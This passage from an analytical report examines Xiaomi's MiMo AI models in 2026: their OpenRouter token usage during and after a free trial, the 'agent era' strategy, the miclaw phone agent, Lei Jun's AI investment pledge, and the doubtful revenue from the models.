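These standings are from March 2026, and leading models have since scored much higher. In July, Opus 4.8 and KAT-Coder-V2.5 both averaged over 93 on PinchBench, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). In August, Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

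Scores from different versions of a test are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave agent tasks more weight in its index in June and has since replaced most of the tests. On its page for Xiaomi's models, the newer flagship, V2.6-Pro, scores 30, far below V2-Pro's 49 in March. V2-Pro has no score on the current version, and Artificial Analysis's *MiMo-V2-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* now marks it as deprecated.

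### A trillion tokens

Xiaomi also cited Pro's usage. Hunter Alpha processed more than a trillion tokens in about a week and led OpenRouter's daily chart on several days. Xiaomi's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange, adds that Pro ranked first in token usage on OpenRouter from 12 to 23 March.

Pro launched on 18 March, so the first week of that period must refer to Hunter Alpha. Developers could use the model for free during almost all of the period, first as Hunter Alpha and then through the free trial, but anyone who called Pro through OpenRouter from software outside the trial had to pay.

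OpenRouter's public figures do not separate people who paid for MiMo-V2-Pro from those who used it for free. OpenRouter ranks free and paid versions of a model separately, and many free models have "(free)" after their names. MiMo-V2-Pro was listed without that label, even though OpenClaw users could get it for free under the same name.

Token counts also don't measure how many people use a model. OpenRouter counts all the text that goes into and comes out of a model, so one long agent job of 200 requests averaging 100,000 tokens each counts as 20 million tokens. A trillion tokens would cover 50,000 such jobs, which fewer than 1,500 developers could run in a week at five jobs a day each. The same total would cover 500 million short chats of 2,000 tokens each.

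Most of the tokens were probably repeats. At the 93% cache rate Xiaomi later measured for agent frameworks, only about 70 billion of each trillion input tokens would have been new text.

The ranking may also understate Pro's use, because it leaves out requests sent through other gateways, such as OpenCode's, and requests that users or apps keep private.

### What heavy use by coding tools shows

Xiaomi pointed out that the apps using Hunter Alpha most were coding tools, and took this as confirmation that the model was usable and reliable in real development work.

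The first half of that conclusion is reasonable. Developers had other free models available, but near the end of the trial Pro processed 4.79 trillion tokens in a week, according to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*. That was about three and a half times the 1.38 trillion processed by Step 3.5 Flash, which was also free. Developers are unlikely to have given so much work to a model that could not call tools or write working code.

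Reliability is harder to infer from usage, because an agent that fails and tries again uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time. Curiosity about its origin also accounted for some of Hunter Alpha's use in its first week.

It is also unsurprising that coding tools topped the list, since they use so many tokens that they dominate OpenRouter in general. Near the end of the trial, OpenRouter's four largest apps across all models were OpenClaw, Kilo Code, Claude Code and Cline, three of which were Xiaomi's partners.

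### Usage after the free trial

The weeks after 2 April are a better test because most developers then had to pay. OpenRouter's saved rankings are undated, but their contents place them in late March and early April.

| Week | Pro's tokens | Pro's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | 4.39 trillion | 1st |
| Around the end of the trial | 4.79 trillion | 1st |
| Early April | 1.76 trillion | 2nd |
| 6–12 April | About 0.6 trillion | Not given |
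| 13–19 April | 1.15 trillion | 4th |

The 4.79 trillion figure may be close to the peak. Digital Applied's *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026) gives a total of 4.65 trillion on 1 April and puts Xiaomi's share of all tokens on OpenRouter at 22.3%.

OpenRouter's early April ranking showed a 60% change for Pro, which is consistent with a fall from about 4.4 trillion tokens the week before. That week may still have included the last days of the trial. Usage then fell further, and by the week of 6–12 April it was 87% below its peak.

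Over the same period, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stayed at about one trillion tokens a week, although both cost more than Pro. The new leader was a free version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus, with 6.27 trillion. Many of Pro's heaviest users had probably come for the free offer and then moved to the next free model. OpenRouter's figures cannot confirm this because they do not track individual users.

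Traffic from the partner tools also fell between the two rankings. Total tokens across all models dropped by 25% for OpenClaw, 38% for Kilo Code and 46% for Cline, but rose by 34% for Claude Code. The rankings don't include the period these app totals cover, so part of the change could be ordinary variation.

Pro's usage recovered somewhat in mid-April. The news site Coinlive, citing OpenRouter's data, reported 1.15 trillion tokens for 13–19 April, up 90% from the previous week. Pro ranked fourth, with 5.6% of all tokens on OpenRouter. If developers paid for all of these tokens and 93% were cached input, they spent roughly $300,000 that week. That would be solid evidence of demand for a month-old model from a company with little history in AI.

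But usage from that week is also hard to interpret because it fell within the free trial in Hermes Agent, and it is unclear whether requests from the trial also passed through OpenRouter. Xiaomi released the V2.5 models a few days later, so there was never a long period when everyone had to pay for Pro and had no newer Xiaomi model to choose.

Amplifying reported that Xiaomi's V2.5 handled about 9.9 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter in late August, twice Pro's peak, and ranked third. This shows demand for a cheaper successor with open weights, but it is little evidence of how many developers would have stayed with Pro.

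Omni was outside the top ten in both full rankings, so it must have used less than 0.82 trillion tokens in the week around the end of the trial, at most about a sixth of Pro's total.

### Missing user numbers

Xiaomi has not said how many people use any of the March models. In its statement to the stock exchange, it reported that in December 2025 its phone assistant, Xiao Ai, had 159.9 million monthly users and its smart home app had 112.7 million. For MiMo, it reported only benchmark ranks and the OpenRouter ranking. The MiMo products were less than a week old at the time, so they could not yet have had monthly figures.

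There also appear to be no public figures for Pro's use in Xiaomi Browser or WPS. Those products probably sent their requests directly to Xiaomi, so OpenRouter's rankings would not include them. The best usage data for the March models therefore come from developers, a small and unusual part of the audience Xiaomi hoped to reach.

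## What did Xiaomi mean by the "agent era", and how did the rollout serve it?

Xiaomi used "agent era" to mean a time when people use AI mainly to get jobs done. Its launch notice for Pro, under the heading "From Chat to Agent", said the model was "built to complete tasks" and no longer limited to answering questions or generating "polished demos". Xiaomi wanted Pro to be the "brain" behind working systems, while other software supplied the tools and ran the actions.

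The idea of an agent era was common in China that spring. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported in early March that 2026 was widely seen as the first "year of AI agents". Its main example was OpenClaw, which could work on tasks around the clock without a new command for each step. According to The Standard, Luo Fuli's team could barely believe how fast the shift from chat to agents came. She wrote that she had seen a team move that quickly before, while building DeepSeek's R1 model.

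Park and Baptista reported for Reuters that Chinese chatbot companies faced intense pressure on prices, and that technology firms hoped agents would bring in more revenue because they use far more tokens. Alibaba and Tencent were pursuing the same opportunity.

### Three models for one agent

Xiaomi intended the three models to work together, with Pro planning, Omni perceiving and acting, and TTS speaking. Suppose someone photographs a courier's missed-delivery card and asks an agent to arrange a new delivery. Omni could read the card, Pro could work out which delivery times fit the person's calendar, Omni could fill in the courier's web form, and TTS could announce the new time.

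No product is known to have combined all three models in March. The closest was MiMo Claw, which had Pro and a multimodal model but apparently no speech. The models' roles also overlapped, because Omni could plan and call tools too. It could have handled the courier's card alone, though Pro could not have read the photograph. In its annual results, Xiaomi presented Omni as a break with earlier multimodal models, which it said emphasized "understanding over execution".

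### Which parts of the rollout were agents?

Judged by whether the model chose its own actions and continued until the task was finished, the rollout was a mixture:

| Part of the rollout | What the model could do | Fit with the "agent era" |
|---|---|---|
| miclaw | Use phone functions, apps and home devices | Close, but only for invited testers |
| MiMo Claw | Gather information, run code and create files | Close |
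| Outside coding and agent tools | Edit files, run commands and use other tools | Close |
| WPS Lingxi | Answer questions and carry out office tasks | Probably close, though evidence from March is thin |
| MiMo Studio chat | Search the web and answer | Loose |
| Xiaomi Browser | Help answer searches | Loose |
| TTS | Turn text into speech | A component, not an agent |

AI search uses a tool, but the user still has to act on the answer. Xiaomi could have offered it without a model built for long tasks. It may have been useful to more people than any of the agents, since the browser comes with Xiaomi's phones, but that would be weak evidence that those people wanted an agent.

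### miclaw, an agent for the phone

miclaw fit Xiaomi's description best, because it could act on a device the user already owned. The company began testing it on 6 March, twelve days before it launched Pro. The test was by invitation only, and according to CnTechPost's *Xiaomi tests Miclaw AI agent to enable system-level phone and IoT control* (2026), it covered five high-end phone models.

According to Gizmochina, the user first gave miclaw permission to use system functions and supported apps. The model then interpreted a request, chose tools and carried out the steps in order. For example, a tester might write, "I'm leaving work, so warm up the flat and tell my sister when I'll be there." The agent could read the phone's location, get the travel time from a map app, turn on the heating and send the message. The loop is the same as in the sales-report example, but it uses phone functions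 instead of files and tests.

Xiaomi could build such an agent more easily than an outside developer because it also makes the phone's operating system, HyperOS. miclaw ran as a system application and could control device functions directly. An agent without that access may have to find the right button on the screen, as Omni did in its shopping test. miclaw also had a memory, which it used to learn what a person usually wanted.

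Direct access makes mistakes more serious, because a model that misinterprets a request may send a real message or change a real setting. Xiaomi advised testers to use miclaw in a controlled environment and to back up all their data first. In August, IT之家's *小米官方“龙虾”Xiaomi miclaw将于9月21日结束封测* (2026) reported that the company was still working on miclaw's stability, power consumption and success rate on complex tasks.

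It is unclear how much the March models contributed to miclaw. The test started before their release, so the first version may have used an older MiMo model. Both Pro and Omni were part of miclaw and WPS Office by 19 March, according to a summary of a Goldman Sachs research note in GMT8 Press' *Goldman Sachs* (2026). This evidence is secondhand, and the bank may have relied on Xiaomi's announcement.

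In April Xiaomi extended the miclaw test, which already covered phones and tablets, to PCs and its Smart Home Screen. In its first-quarter results, Xiaomi said miclaw was among the first agents in mainland China to pass an evaluation by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Xiaomi gave no score or success rate.

miclaw never became a public product. Xiaomi shut it down on 21 September, after about six months, and it did not work on the new HyperOS 4. Testers who moved to the HyperOS 4 beta could apply for three free months of the "expert mode" of XiaoAi, Xiaomi's established voice assistant. The company apparently decided to put agent functions into an assistant that people already used instead of launching a second one.

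### "Human × Car × Home"

Xiaomi calls its overall strategy "Human × Car × Home", and wants its phones, cars and household appliances to work together. An agent could make that combination more valuable, because one request could involve several devices. At a trade fair in Barcelona in March, Angus Ng, director of communications for Xiaomi International, spoke of "extending intelligence beyond the screen", according to Tech Edition's *Xiaomi advances AI-driven human, car and home ecosystem at MWC 2026*.

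The potential audience was huge. Besides the 754 million monthly users of its phones and tablets, Xiaomi reported 1.08 billion other connected devices at the end of 2025, not counting laptops. By September 2026, it counted 772 million monthly users and more than 1.2 billion connected devices.

At the end of 2025, only 22.7 million users had connected five or more Xiaomi devices, equal to about 3% of monthly users. They had the most to gain from an agent that could coordinate all their devices. Someone whose only Xiaomi product was a phone would mostly need the agent to work with other companies' apps, which Xiaomi does not control. Xiaomi planned to connect more of these apps through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common format for describing programs' functions to a model.

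The car was the least developed part of the strategy, at least for miclaw. Lei Jun described the agent as deeply integrated with Xiaomi's people, car and home products, but cars were not among the four kinds of device that Xiaomi said miclaw ran on in the spring.

Home agents were further along. In November 2025 Xiaomi had introduced Miloco, which uses a MiMo model to run a smart home. Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* describes an open-source second version from June 2026, which is meant to recognize people, remember things and act without a command.

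### Lei Jun's 60 billion yuan

On 19 March, the day after the models came out, Lei pledged to invest at least 60 billion yuan (about $8.7 billion) in AI over three years. At the launch of a new SU7 car, he said that individuals and companies "need to actively embrace this AI era". RTHK (2026) noted that he did not specify what the investment would target.

The pledge was a modest increase over Xiaomi's existing plans. It averages 20 billion yuan a year, and the company had already announced 16 billion for AI research in 2026. Lei said the actual 2026 budget now exceeded that figure. For comparison, Xiaomi spent 33.1 billion yuan on all research and development in 2025.

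Reported spending has so far been lower. Yang Jingli's *小米Q3财报出炉* (2026) reports that Xiaomi spent 27.4 billion yuan on research and development in the first nine months of 2026, and that AI accounted for "over 30%" of it. That is at least 8.2 billion yuan, or about 11 billion over a full year at that rate. The share may be well above 30%, and Lei's figure may also include computers and data centers, which companies normally record as capital spending.

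Xiaomi's shares rose as much as 5.8% on 19 March after the company revealed that it had built Hunter Alpha (Reuters, *Mystery AI Model Was Xiaomi's, Not DeepSeek's*, 2026). The next day they closed 8.6% lower, at HK$33.20, during a wider market decline (Zhang, *Xiaomi to Invest Over USD8.7 Billion in AI During Next Three Years*, 2026).

Xiaomi's shares rose before Lei's pledge and fell after it. But the fall doesn't show that investors disliked the AI spending, because the new car also went on sale that evening, at a lower price than its predecessor. The share price had also been weak for months. Caixin Global's *Xiaomi EV Unit Posts Profit but Smartphone Business Falters* (2026) reported that Xiaomi had bought back HK$4.7 billion of shares in less than three months without stopping the slump.

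### Why own the model?

Owning a model, rather than building its agents on another company's, gave Xiaomi something to sell to developers and let it adapt the model to its own products without depending on a supplier's prices or plans. In May, the company said it would "take the agent as the core" of its approach to operating systems, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Xiaomi outlines AI-first roadmap as MiMo tokens and Miclaw shape product strategy*. Xiaomi was relying on MiMo and its token subscriptions both to earn money and to encourage use of its products.

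Goldman Sachs analysts saw the main advantage in combining AI with Xiaomi's operating system and chips. They expected steady progress to improve the market's view of the company's long-term value but warned that heavier research spending could reduce near-term profit, according to Analytics Insight's *Xiaomi Stock Jumps as New AI Models and SU7 Update Lift Investor* (2026). In March, Lei said Xiaomi had a good chance of combining its own chip, operating system and AI model in one device that year. The Xiaomi 18 Fold, a folding phone from the autumn, has the company's XRING O3 chip and a MiMo model that runs on the phone.

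### Why it might not pay

Low prices are the most obvious problem. In its second-quarter results, Xiaomi reported that V2.5 had processed 10.5 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of July, more than any other model. That was nine times Pro's total for the week of 13–19 April. If 93% of the text came from the cache and users paid Xiaomi's list price for all of it, the July tokens would have brought in only about $130,000, not counting the higher price of output. The same calculation gives about $300,000 for Pro's April total. Even at V2.5-Pro's prices, the July tokens would have brought in only about $355,000.

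Processing tokens also became cheaper for Xiaomi, so it may still earn a profit on them. The published accounts are not detailed enough to tell, but they show that the gross margin of the segment containing cars and AI fell from 26.4% to 19.2% in a year. Xiaomi attributed the fall to the cost of its AI business, more expensive components, and a smaller share of sales from its SU7 Ultra sports car.

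Xiaomi does not publish MiMo's revenue separately. In the second quarter, it was part of a one-billion-yuan category that also included car repairs and accessories and made up less than 1% of Xiaomi's revenue. The category grew by about 150 million yuan from the previous quarter, but car services accounted for some of that, so MiMo's revenue probably grew by less. Even the full billion would cover little more than a third of Xiaomi's average quarterly spending on AI research, which probably includes robots as well as language models.

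In November, Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, told investors that API use and AI revenue had continued to grow in the third quarter. Yang Hui (2026) notes in *1072亿元，小米集团最新“成绩单”出炉！卢伟冰谈内存涨价，透露具身机器人聚焦三大方向* that Lu gave no figures for either. Yang Jingli concluded that Xiaomi's investments in AI, robots and chips had mainly produced technology and product trials, and had not yet fully turned into large-scale revenue.

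Xiaomi also depended on other people's software. MiMo Claw ran on OpenClaw, MiMo Code began as a copy of OpenCode, and the free trial reached developers through tools that let them switch to a competitor from a menu. Heavy use of Pro in those tools therefore did not give Xiaomi lasting customers, as the drop in April suggests. The open-source licenses reduce the risk from a project changing direction, since Xiaomi can keep developing its own copy.

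Xiaomi was also less able to afford the investment by the end of the year. Its net profit for the third quarter fell by 68% to 3.9 billion yuan, mainly because of expensive memory chips and stronger competition, according to Yicai's *Xiaomi’s Third-Quarter Profit Plunges 68% as Memory Chip Costs Keep Rising* (2026). Lu said the company would keep increasing its investment in AI, chips and robots.

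### Later agent products

The products Xiaomi released after the March models suggest that the "agent era" was more than a launch slogan. The clearest example is MiMo Desktop. Xiaomi announced its test version in September under the heading "From answering questions to delivering results", which closely matches its language about Pro. The program can produce documents, spreadsheets and web pages, and users can have it change only a selected part of the result. Outside China, it can also operate the mouse and keyboard. Users can record a routine task once and have the program repeat it.

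MiMo Desktop also gives Xiaomi more control than it had in outside tools. The program chooses the model and agent framework for each job, with a cheaper model for simple work and the flagship for difficult work. It can also divide a large job among several agents. Later in September, Xiaomi made it widely available for Windows and macOS (Mehta, 2026, *Move over, Claude and ChatGPT*). By November, three of the five products on Xiaomi's MiMo home page were agents (Desktop, Code and Claw), and the other two were the API and the chat site.

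XiaoAi could bring agents to many more people. In August, Xiaomi added MiMo to version 2.0 of the assistant, in the HyperOS 4 beta, to plan tasks and create content. The company says it optimized the assistant for jobs that involve several apps or devices, the kind of work it had tested with miclaw. XiaoAi had 175.9 million monthly users in September, but that figure includes people who only set alarms or play music. The expert-mode tier that Xiaomi gave miclaw's testers normally cost 149 yuan a month, reduced to 99 yuan in August. Even the reduced price was about five times that of MiMo Claw, so the number of people who pay for the tier would be a much better measure of demand than XiaoAi's monthly users.
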